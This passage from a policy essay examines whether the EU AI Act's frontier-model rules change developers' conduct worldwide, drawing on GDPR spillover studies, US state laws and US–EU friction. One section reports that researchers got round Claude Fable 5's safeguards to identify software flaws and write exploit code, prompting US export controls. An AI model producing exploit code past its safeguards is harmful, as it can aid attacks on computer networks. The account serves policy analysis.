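**Weight security.** A thief who copies a model's weights from a data centre in Oregon has the same model that Europeans use, so guarding only the European copies would not protect it. The Act's security duty makes no exception for copies outside Europe, and a developer could escape it in other markets only by giving Europe a different model. Protecting every site costs far more than protecting one, but the labs already have a strong commercial reason to do it, so the Act may add less security than the duty's global reach suggests.

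**Risk evaluation.** If a test shows that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, that finding holds wherever the model is used. Testing is mostly a fixed cost, so a lab saves nothing by ignoring the result outside Europe. But it could save money by limiting its safeguards to Europe. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year running its models for customers, a tenth of it on European traffic, and a filter for dangerous requests adds 2% to that cost. Using the filter worldwide would cost $200 million a year, while using it only in Europe would cost $20 million.

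A lab that filtered only in Europe to save that $180 million would take a serious risk. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that if a company's European checks reveal a fault, an American court might decide that the company had good reason to expect the same fault in the US. The Commission could also object, because Article 55 covers systemic risks "at Union level", and an attack on a Munich hospital is a risk to the EU wherever the attacker's account is registered. On that argument, which no court has considered, a Europe-only filter might not satisfy the Act.

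When a provider posts a training-data summary on a public website, readers outside the EU can see it as soon as readers inside the EU can. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected companies to share documentation widely, since some customers would find it useful and few would object. However, providers don't have to publish most of their other documents.

**Incident reports.** A lab can easily report incidents to the AI Office and no one else. Limiting the monitoring behind those reports to Europe is harder, because a lab that watches for models escaping its test environments would have little reason to watch only for escapes that affect Europeans. The lab could therefore get better at noticing incidents everywhere while reporting them only to the AI Office.

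**Content labels.** A company can show a notice that the user is talking to a machine, or turn on a watermark, based on where the account is located. Extending either to the rest of the world takes almost no computing power, so the decision depends on whether customers mind. If a lab watermarked only the text its European users generated, Europeans would still read plenty of unmarked text generated in America, which may be one reason for a company to use a single watermark for everyone.

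**Product features** are usually easy to vary by region. After a change in the rules, Tesla used a software update to limit its driver-assistance system in Europe without changing its cars elsewhere. Meta launched its assistant in Europe without the image generator. An AI lab can likewise switch off a voice mode or an agent's browser access in Europe, as long as it can tell roughly where its customers are.

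Premise 6 is therefore too broad as a prediction. The theory gives good reasons to expect European rules on weight security and testing to affect the models that everyone uses, and equally good reasons to expect restrictions on features to stay in Europe. Changes to filters and other safeguards around a model could spread worldwide or stay in Europe.

### Work for everyone, results for Brussels

The sceptic can accept all this and reply that developers may do the work once but show the results only to the AI Office. The office must keep model reports confidential, so neither an American regulator nor an Indian company deciding whether to buy the model would see the full test results.

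This objection is strong if the purpose is accountability, but weaker if the purpose is to make models safer, because a lab that fixes a flaw fixes it for every customer who uses the same weights. The confidential file may also have some effect outside Europe. Lawyers in an American lawsuit could ask the court to order the company to hand it over, and managers who know this have a reason to act on a bad test result.

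A company that fears American lawsuits might avoid documenting its models' faults by ordering narrower tests or telling its staff to write less down. Siegmann and Anderljung also suggest that some companies could separate their European products and risk teams so that faults found in Europe would seem irrelevant elsewhere. This would be expensive for a frontier lab, which would need models different enough to make that claim believable. Writing vague reports would be a cheaper defence, and it would be up to the AI Office to notice them.

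The Office's findings could influence other governments even if the documents stay secret. interface's *From Code to Compliance* suggests that the Code could give officials badly needed insight into frontier companies and produce evidence for later rules, if the Office can implement it. Without naming companies, the Office could, for instance, publish which kinds of test had missed dangerous abilities. That would help a regulator in Canada or Japan more than copying the Act would.

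### What if a weak law spreads?

Under Bradford's theory, a rule can spread without being good. Crum describes a 2024 argument by the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with tools borrowed from product-safety law. If the Act became the global standard, other countries would copy an approach that protects those rights poorly, and might think it was enough.

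Product-safety law works best when a regulator can estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. This is much harder for a system that slightly disadvantages some applicants each time a city allocates housing than for a toaster that might catch fire. Each housing decision may look minor, but together they can shut a group of people out of a neighbourhood, and a company could follow every technical step in the law and still miss that harm.

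The objection is weaker for the dangers that set frontier models apart. Theft of a model's weights, or help with a cyberattack, is closer to the hazards safety engineers know how to handle, though they can't yet estimate the probabilities well. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and Almada and Radu's criticism applies fully to those harms. A similar worry applies to frontier models because the Code lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds. If that approach spread, companies would set their own limits in many more countries, often under regulators with even fewer experts than the AI Office.

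Other governments can borrow parts of the Act without copying all of it. Crum finds the Act so procedural and open-ended that its influence will more likely resemble "experimentalist governance", in which regulators facing the same uncertainty try different rules, watch the results and borrow what works. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) likewise treats the EU's rules as a source of lessons, even as many countries move away from binding regulation of AI. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, also expects the Act to have limited reach as a global standard, which would limit both its benefits and the damage from its flaws.

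Borrowing selectively from the Act works only if other governments can see which parts have failed. A country that copies the text in 2027 will do so before the high-risk duties have been in force for long, and perhaps before the Commission has finished its first case against a frontier developer.

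## Evidence on whether EU rules have changed conduct elsewhere

The best data on premise 6 come from privacy law. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, and researchers can see from outside how websites treat visitors in different countries. Their findings differ on how far the GDPR's protections have spread, partly because some studies measure what companies do and others measure what they promise.

### Websites after the GDPR

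While a web page loads, it usually contacts other companies' servers to fetch adverts, count visitors or play videos, which lets those companies collect data about the visitor. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted, roughly every two weeks from May 2017 to November 2018. They sorted the sites by where their owners and audiences were, and estimated how much the count changed when the GDPR took effect.

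| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The websites in the bottom row had no duty to change anything, so their 2.2% fall looks like a de facto Brussels effect. But the fall was small. These sites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so it amounts to one domain fewer on every third site. It had also reversed by November 2018, when the sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR.

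Even this small fall may overstate the GDPR's effect. Peukert and colleagues had no clean control group, because the law took effect everywhere at once. They also point out that companies outside the EU often couldn't tell whether it applied to them. Some may have removed trackers as a precaution and put them back when no regulator complained.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) also finds little spillover. Its main estimate is that the GDPR reduced the number of trackers on a publisher's site by about 3.9. A stricter comparison, between Europeans on European sites and Americans on non-European sites, gives a reduction of 2.9. If many publishers had extended the protections to Americans, the stricter comparison should have given the larger reduction, because its American group was the least exposed to the law.

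### What companies promised Americans

In spring 2018, Google and Facebook announced privacy changes for users everywhere, and many people took this as proof of the Brussels effect. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter (2022) used weekly copies of 693 websites' privacy policies to check whether other companies had done the same. Between April and July 2018, the average policy grew by 16.7% on American sites and 59.6% on European sites.

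Longer policies don't necessarily give anyone more rights, so Frankenreiter also had coders check a sample of 150 American sites by hand against nine GDPR requirements, such as telling people they can have their data erased. In October 2018, 52 of the sites met most of the requirements for European customers, but only 10 did so for Americans.

A company can limit a data right to users in some jurisdictions with a few words in its policy. In April 2018 Airbnb told users that they could ask for their data to be erased. By January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

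The theory's usual explanation for the spread of EU rules is that maintaining separate versions costs too much. Frankenreiter tested this on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. If cost were the reason, small sites should have been the most likely to treat everyone alike, because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of a second system. Instead, large sites were more likely to do so, as were dating and adult sites, whose customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy. With only 70 sites, this evidence is suggestive at best, but it points to customer demand more than to the cost of running two versions.

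In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion. Of the 177 firms they studied, 75% used the same privacy policy for Americans and Europeans, and they think the cost of following different standards helps explain why. They found no evidence that firms did this out of fear of European fines. In an interview for NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, Marotta-Wurgler said the strongest predictor of the EU rules' spread was a physical presence in the EU. Colleagues in a European office may persuade the American head office to take the law seriously.

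The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the samples differ and because a company can use one policy everywhere but give some rights only to Europeans, as Airbnb did. Still, the finding about offices is encouraging for the EU, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have staff there.

### A Brussels shield

A company can break the promises in its policies. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) looked at conduct again, eight years after the GDPR took effect. They visited 420 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries and recorded the trackers each site contacted before the visitor clicked on anything. The sites made 50.5% fewer tracker connections on average when visited from Germany and Spain than when visited from the eight countries outside the EU.

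They also recorded which sites showed a cookie banner:

- 119 sites showed one in all ten countries;
- 97 showed none anywhere;
- 72 showed one in exactly two countries, and for 68 of these the two were Germany and Spain.

Yu and colleagues call the 119 sites evidence of a moderate Brussels effect. That may overstate the effect, because most of the other countries also require some kind of notice. For many of the remaining sites, they prefer the term "Brussels shield", since the law protects people in the EU but changes little for everyone else.

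The privacy studies suggest that frontier AI developers will probably apply a measure only in Europe if they can easily limit it to that market, as with a content label or a filter. The studies offer little evidence about safeguards that are hard to divide between markets, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

### Companies that cite the AI Act

In 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation published the largest set of figures so far on the Act's influence outside Europe. It analysed 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari cited this in the Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* as evidence that the rules were shaping practices well beyond the EU.

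The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those mentioned the Act. That is about 205 companies, of which roughly 96, or 3% of the whole dataset, are outside the EU. About 34 of those 96 (35%) are American. The Foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based".

A company headquartered outside the EU may follow the Act because it is legally required to, rather than voluntarily. Hajdari first writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that the Act applies to any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU. Many of the 96 probably cite the law because it binds them. That would be extraterritorial application, and it would be little evidence of how they treat customers elsewhere.

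A company can also cite a law without complying with it. An American bank, for example, might write that it is "monitoring the EU AI Act" and change nothing. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, the data come from public disclosures and companies' survey answers, so nobody inspected what the companies do. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of companies in the dataset carry out no AI impact assessments. Companies outside the EU that cite the Act do somewhat better than European ones on basics such as board oversight, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to mention new laws.

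*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an optimistic commentary on the figures in The Brussels Times, concedes that mentions in company policies aren't the real test. The figures are even weaker evidence for frontier models. About a dozen companies have published safety frameworks for frontier AI, so even if all of them were among the 96, they would make up only about an eighth of the group. Most of the rest buy AI or build products on other companies' models, so Articles 53 and 55 don't apply to them.

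### Frontier developers before and after the Code

Evidence on the developers themselves has to come from their own documents. The most useful date for a before-and-after comparison is 10 July 2025, when the Commission published the Code of Practice.

Most leading American developers had safety frameworks before that date. OpenAI's and Anthropic's date from 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than half of which announced theirs in 2025.

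*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites frameworks from NAVER, a South Korean internet company, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Neither has signed the Code, and Meta hasn't either. The promise made in Seoul explains all three companies' frameworks better than the Code does.

The Code could still have made existing frameworks stricter. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

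The weak points included things the Code asks for. Signatories are supposed to define measurable risk tiers, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. The Code was only five months old, and companies may have sent the AI Office more precise versions that the public could not see.

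OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published safety reports on major models well before the Code, though not always on time. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing its model card. xAI provides the most suggestive evidence that the Code changed conduct. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, signed the Code's safety chapter a few weeks later, and published a model card in August.

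That sequence is consistent with the Code having had an effect, but there are other explanations. Researchers at rival labs had publicly criticised xAI for the omission. Because Grok 4 came out before 2 August 2025, the Act also gave xAI two more years to document it.

**Security.** *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a study of how well companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments. They did worst on securing model weights and best on content provenance, such as watermarking. Anthropic tightened its security under its own framework when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, two months before the Code came out. Any improvement since then would protect customers everywhere. But developers say little publicly about their security because details would help thieves, so outsiders can't tell whether the Code has made a difference.

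Anthropic's watermarking of Claude's text, which it explained in August 2026, is the best example of a worldwide change that followed an EU rule. OpenAI may do the same. It already marks images and is extending this to audio. It says it is working on other kinds of output, including text, "consistent with" its commitments under a second EU code, which covers AI-generated content. A cheap label is one of the easiest measures to limit to Europe, so its spread elsewhere counts against premise 6. However, watermarking is not closely related to the dangers that the Act's systemic-risk rules address.

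The table sorts these practices by where they apply.

| Practice | Before the Code | Since the Code | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public at most leading American developers | Extra explanation of how it matches the Code | Worldwide, with an unredacted copy for the AI Office |
| Safety report on a model | Public for most major releases | A separate model report | Public version worldwide, model report only for the AI Office |
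| Weight security | Voluntary promises, unevenly kept | Little public evidence | Worldwide, if it has changed |
| Text watermark | Rare | In use at Anthropic, planned at OpenAI | Apparently worldwide |
| Incident report to a regulator | No general duty | OpenAI's reports on the German wiki and Hugging Face | EU |

So most of what developers do worldwide began before the Code, and most of what they have added since is sent to regulators in Brussels. That supports premise 6 as a description of the first year and a half. The Act may still have had an effect elsewhere, because a developer may have run more tests or fixed more faults in order to write a confidential report.

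### Why the cause is hard to identify

The Code seems to build partly on what companies were already doing, so where a developer's practice matches it, companies may have influenced the Code rather than the other way around.

The dates also don't show whether EU rules changed what companies did. The EU's member states gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so companies that made promises there already knew a European law was coming. Those that published frameworks in February 2025 had also seen two drafts of the Code. They may have been preparing for the EU's rules, keeping their Seoul promises, or both.

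California passed its own law in September 2025, which is another possible cause of changes in developers' conduct. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit "emerging legal requirements", and gives the EU's Code as one example. If one document serves several laws, outsiders cannot tell which one it was written for. Models also became more capable over the same period, so a company worried about its own product would have added safeguards even without new laws.

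A better test is a duty that requires something developers weren't already doing. One example is the duty to publish a summary of training data, which the largest developers ignored for months while the AI Office couldn't fine them. Another is text watermarking, on which Anthropic acted around the time enforcement began. Two cases are too few for a conclusion, but both suggest that enforcement affects developers' conduct more than a rule alone does. If so, the evidence from before August 2026 may understate how much the Act can change conduct.

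### California, New York and Illinois

American states have passed the laws that most resemble the EU's rules for frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The table compares both laws with the Act and the Code. The figures for New York and California's deadline for reporting incidents come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

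| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full copy to the AI Office, public summary only when needed | Public | Public |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days for the main types of harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

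US state laws are stricter than the AI Act about publication. Researchers in Europe can read a developer's whole framework more because of California's law than because of the AI Act. California's law also requires frameworks to cover models that a company uses only internally, as Stelling and colleagues point out, while the AI Act's coverage of such models is doubtful. The EU's penalties are much harsher, and the maximum EU fine for Anthropic in 2027 would be roughly 1,500 times California's. California also has no equivalent of the AI Office's power to demand a model's weights and test the model.

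All three laws rely on a safety framework that the developer writes. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of legal rules, quotes SB 53's finding that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily as "an industry best practice". California's legislators objected that not every developer reported consistently enough. By this account, California and the EU both turned the same company practice into law, so the similarity need not mean that California borrowed from Europe.

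The history of SB 53 also looks mostly American. It followed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill from February 2024 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Both bills used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which had appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and is ten times the EU's threshold.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that California treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This resembles the lobbying that could turn de facto spread into de jure spread, where other governments adopt the EU's rules. But OpenAI was asking to avoid a second set of rules rather than to impose the EU's rules on its competitors. California's SB 53 doesn't accept the EU's Code as a substitute for complying with state rules.

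The clearest borrowing is between US states. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, she presented it as building on California's, and lawmakers agreed to amend it to match California's more closely. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The AI Act doesn't require such audits, so it can't have been the model for that requirement.

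The Act may have influenced American laws in ways that are hard to detect from their text. European officials and researchers have talked to their American counterparts throughout, and a legislator can copy an idea without citing it. The Act may also have made state laws easier to pass, since a company that writes a framework for the EU can't easily claim that it is impossible to write one for California.

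### Few imitators so far

Outside the United States, the Act has inspired far fewer laws than the GDPR did. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), which criticizes the EU's influence, reports that by 2018 commentators could list countries following Europe on privacy, including Colombia, South Korea and Bermuda. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, looked for countries following the AI Act in the same way and found few.

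South Korea passed an AI Basic Act in December 2024. The law uses European terms such as "risk" and "transparency", but it doesn't require heavy inspections before launch. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. It also comes with tax breaks and research money for Korean AI companies.

Brazil has come closer to adopting rules like the EU's. In late 2024 its Senate approved a bill that also sorts AI systems by level of risk, though industry had persuaded senators to soften some of the rules for high-risk systems before the vote. The bill then went to the lower house.

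**Canada** began work in 2022 on a bill that resembled the EU's approach. Bologa counted it as a possible imitation, but the bill had lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Bologa also mentions Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the EU's but little capacity to enforce them, and Norway, which is adopting the Act itself. Norway is weak evidence of imitation because it belongs to the European Economic Area and adopts much EU market law anyway. Greenleaf adds Chile, whose legislature has drawn on the Act. These laws and bills deal mainly with uses of AI. None of these countries has many frontier developers, so even a faithful copy of the Act would do little to change how OpenAI or DeepSeek builds a model.

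Bologa gives several reasons for the Act's slow spread. The Act combines product-safety checks, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law, which makes it hard for other countries to copy. The EU also legislated before governments had reached much international agreement. Companies have to pay for documentation and audits before they earn anything, which deters countries that hope to build an AI industry.

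The countries that have chosen an approach so far have mostly chosen a lighter one than the EU's. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) likewise finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. Siegmann and Anderljung were more hopeful in 2022, when they tentatively concluded that other governments would probably copy parts of the EU's regime. They may yet be right, since Brazil could pass its bill, and CEPA accepts that a serious AI accident might lead politicians to look for a ready-made law.

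Even when a country copies an EU law, companies may not change what they do. South Korea's privacy law requires people to opt in to tracking, as the GDPR does. But when Yu and colleagues visited sites popular in South Korea, 75.9% of them connected to at least one tracker and only 1.8% showed a cookie banner.

Crum expects governments to learn from each other instead of simply copying the EU, and argues that the Act contains two competing experiments. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses of AI, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally, and nobody knows yet which approach will work better.

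The American laws are better described as mutual learning than as the Brussels effect. Mutual learning also has a precedent in privacy law. California and four other states require companies to respect a browser signal that automatically refuses tracking, and Yu and colleagues report that the EU is now moving towards such signals.

Crum's account is weak because almost any mixture of similar and different laws would fit it. In 2025, he was also predicting the Act's influence rather than measuring it. Real mutual learning requires governments to copy rules because they worked, but so far the states have passed their laws before anyone had results to study. The Illinois audits may provide some results. If they uncover problems that developers' own reports missed, the EU will have a reason to require audits too.

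## How the United States and China affect what the EU can enforce

Some American states now ask frontier developers for part of what the EU asks, but the federal government has spent much of the past two years attacking European digital laws. Premise 7 of the sceptical argument is that home governments can shield developers from the EU, or overrule it. Home governments have three relevant powers. They can *shield* their companies by deterring the EU from enforcing rules against them. They can impose *rules of their own*, which may conflict with the EU's or support them. They can also decide *who abroad may use* a model.

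### American threats over digital laws

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. Ten days later President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes, and the White House singled out the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act. In August Trump also threatened to limit exports of American chips to countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

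The United States began singling out European companies and people after the Commission fined X in December 2025. The US Trade Representative named companies that might face fees or restrictions in America, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the country. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. In 2026 the Justice Department supported X in the EU's court.

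Most of this anger was about social media and competition. The commentary in The Brussels Times attributes the backlash partly to a belief that the DSA violates the American right to free speech. That complaint doesn't fit the AI Act's rules for frontier models very well, since requiring developers to protect a model's weights from theft doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

The United States has directly opposed those rules at least once, in April 2025, when its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice.

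### What the pressure changed

The Commission published the Code three months later, including its safety chapter, and the duties for general-purpose models and their enforcement both began on schedule. Dozens of European companies, including Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, had also sought a delay. In July 2025 they asked for a two-year pause that would have covered these duties.

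US pressure had more effect on other parts of EU law. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, the EU confirmed that it would not charge large internet companies for using its telecoms networks, an idea American companies had opposed. The next month, the Commission delayed a €2.95 billion fine against Google's advertising business for several days after its trade commissioner reportedly objected, then imposed it.

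The cause of the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules is less clear. In November 2025 the Financial Times quoted an EU official saying that Brussels was "engaging" with the Trump administration over changes to the Act. But the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and European industry was demanding the same delay. American pressure may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

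The economist Cristina Caffarra makes a similar claim about Europe's plans to buy more of its own technology. She says the Commission weakened the plans under pressure from Washington, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). She may be right, but she leads a campaign for European suppliers and is likely to attribute weaker rules to outside pressure.

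More worryingly, fear of retaliation could make the AI Office ask developers for less. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff would come to roughly €5.3 billion a year, about four times the largest fine the Commission could impose on Anthropic in 2027. American importers would pay part of the tariff, but European carmakers and drug companies would still complain loudly to their governments, and they have nothing to gain from a case about a model's risk assessment.

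There is no good evidence yet that US threats have weakened enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under another law that the White House had specifically attacked, so the threats haven't stopped it from punishing American companies. The OpenAI and Anthropic investigations may have slipped from December to January, which could reflect caution about Washington or just a small office running late.

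### Nineteen days in June

The second and third powers came together in June 2026, when the US government took two American models away from everybody.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a way for the government to vet the most advanced models before release. Participation would be voluntary, as Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported. The order also ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

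A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then got round some of those safeguards. They got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

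*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' disagreement about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the technique could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic complied even though it objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no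 details of the security concern.

The department probably used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it immediately needs a licence for a particular export. Officials can send one without first publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. The government had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

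Its legal basis was shaky. When someone in Paris sends a prompt to a computer in Virginia, the model's weights stay in Virginia, so it isn't clear that anything has been exported. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring this kind of remote access under export law, which suggests that the law didn't already cover it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also found that export law fit this use poorly, and no court had time to rule on the question.

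The department restored access for Americans first, letting more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the promises Anthropic had to make in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. OpenAI, meanwhile, had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

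### Who holds the stronger lever

The US government got Anthropic to withdraw its best models in one evening. The European Commission also has emergency powers, but it has never used them on a frontier model, and they would cover only the European market.

The American order also changed the product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and that this classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Users worldwide got the new classifier, so Anthropic's home government had changed a frontier model for everyone in under three weeks, which the EU has yet to do.

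It is doubtful that this made anyone safer. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including one of its own small older models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Still, Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* reports that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm had been misleading.

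Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch" aimed at them. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks they misread it. In Christakis's account, US officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everybody, including Americans. When the company refused, the officials used the only strong legal tool they had, export law, which happens to treat Americans and foreigners differently. This account is persuasive about the government's motive on 12 June, but it explains less well why American organisations got Mythos back while a French hospital's security team would still have been waiting.

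For the AI Act, such an order's effect on the AI Office's powers matters more than its motive. Because the Office's evaluators are foreign nationals, a developer would have to break either European or American law if the Commission demanded access to a model while an order like June's was in force. If it refused the Commission, it could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If it wilfully breached American export law, its managers could go to prison for up to 20 years. The developer would almost certainly obey the American order, and it could plausibly tell a European court that it had no choice.

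The conflict would be sharpest over model weights. The Commission's July 2026 rules let it request a copy of them, and its evaluators would learn more from that than from any other form of access. But Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, since sending them to Brussels would be an export under any definition.

US controls have not yet blocked an AI Office demand for access, because Lutnick lifted them a month before the office could make one. But they have already disrupted access the EU had negotiated. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that in early June the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. The US order blocked that access within days. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the US government on access for foreign partners.

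Premise 7 is so far weak on shielding, because American threats have not visibly altered the rules for frontier models. It is much stronger on access, because an American order can cut off Europe's access to a model that the EU is trying to regulate, or stop the developer from showing it to European officials. But such an order wouldn't let a developer sell an unsafe model in Europe, and the United States can't force a model into the European market on its own terms unless the Commission gives way.

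### How Europe reacted

The Commission said it was assessing how the US export controls on Anthropic affected European users and that such measures "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen said Europe was "not a security risk" and the episode showed that it needed its own technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the episode as a further step towards treating such cut-offs as normal.

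On 3 June, nine days before the order, the Commission proposed a package meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to attract €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. Nolan points out that the Commission hadn't settled where the money would come from.

The Decoder reported that some European experts wanted massive joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access to foreign models through contracts and trade policy. A contract would help if a company changed its mind about providing access, but it would not have helped on 12 June, when Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers and couldn't.

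There was also a downside for the United States. A technology industry source told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI. This limits how often Washington can use the power, although there is little sign yet that European businesses are leaving. Anthropic's revenue was far higher in the quarter that began on the day Fable came back than in the previous quarter.

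### Chinese developers and Beijing's rules

China's developers have mostly avoided engaging with the Act. None of the major ones has signed the Code, and DeepSeek at first told Italy's privacy regulator that European law didn't apply to it.

Tencent began publishing its Hunyuan models in late 2024 under a licence that covers the whole world except the EU, Britain and South Korea. Tencent hasn't had to explain the exclusions, but all three places regulate AI or data fairly strictly. DeepSeek and Alibaba, by contrast, have released leading models under standard open-source licences that let anyone use them, including Europeans.

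Chinese AI companies face rules at home. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to keep the output in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under an accompanying standard, which lists 31 risks, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

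These duties are stricter than the EU's in one respect, because the authorities can keep a chatbot off the market until they are satisfied. But most of them concern what a model tells Chinese users, and they don't apply to a service that people in mainland China can't use. The closest thing to Article 55 is a voluntary commitment from December 2024, in which 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised to test their models for dangers and to protect the models. A company that keeps that promise would already have done some of the work for an EU risk assessment. But it would have no duty to show the results to Brussels, and Chinese data law could stop it from doing so.

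Open weights reduce the EU's influence further, partly because of the computing threshold. The usual estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses for each word fragment, and then by the number of fragments in its training data. For DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, that gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

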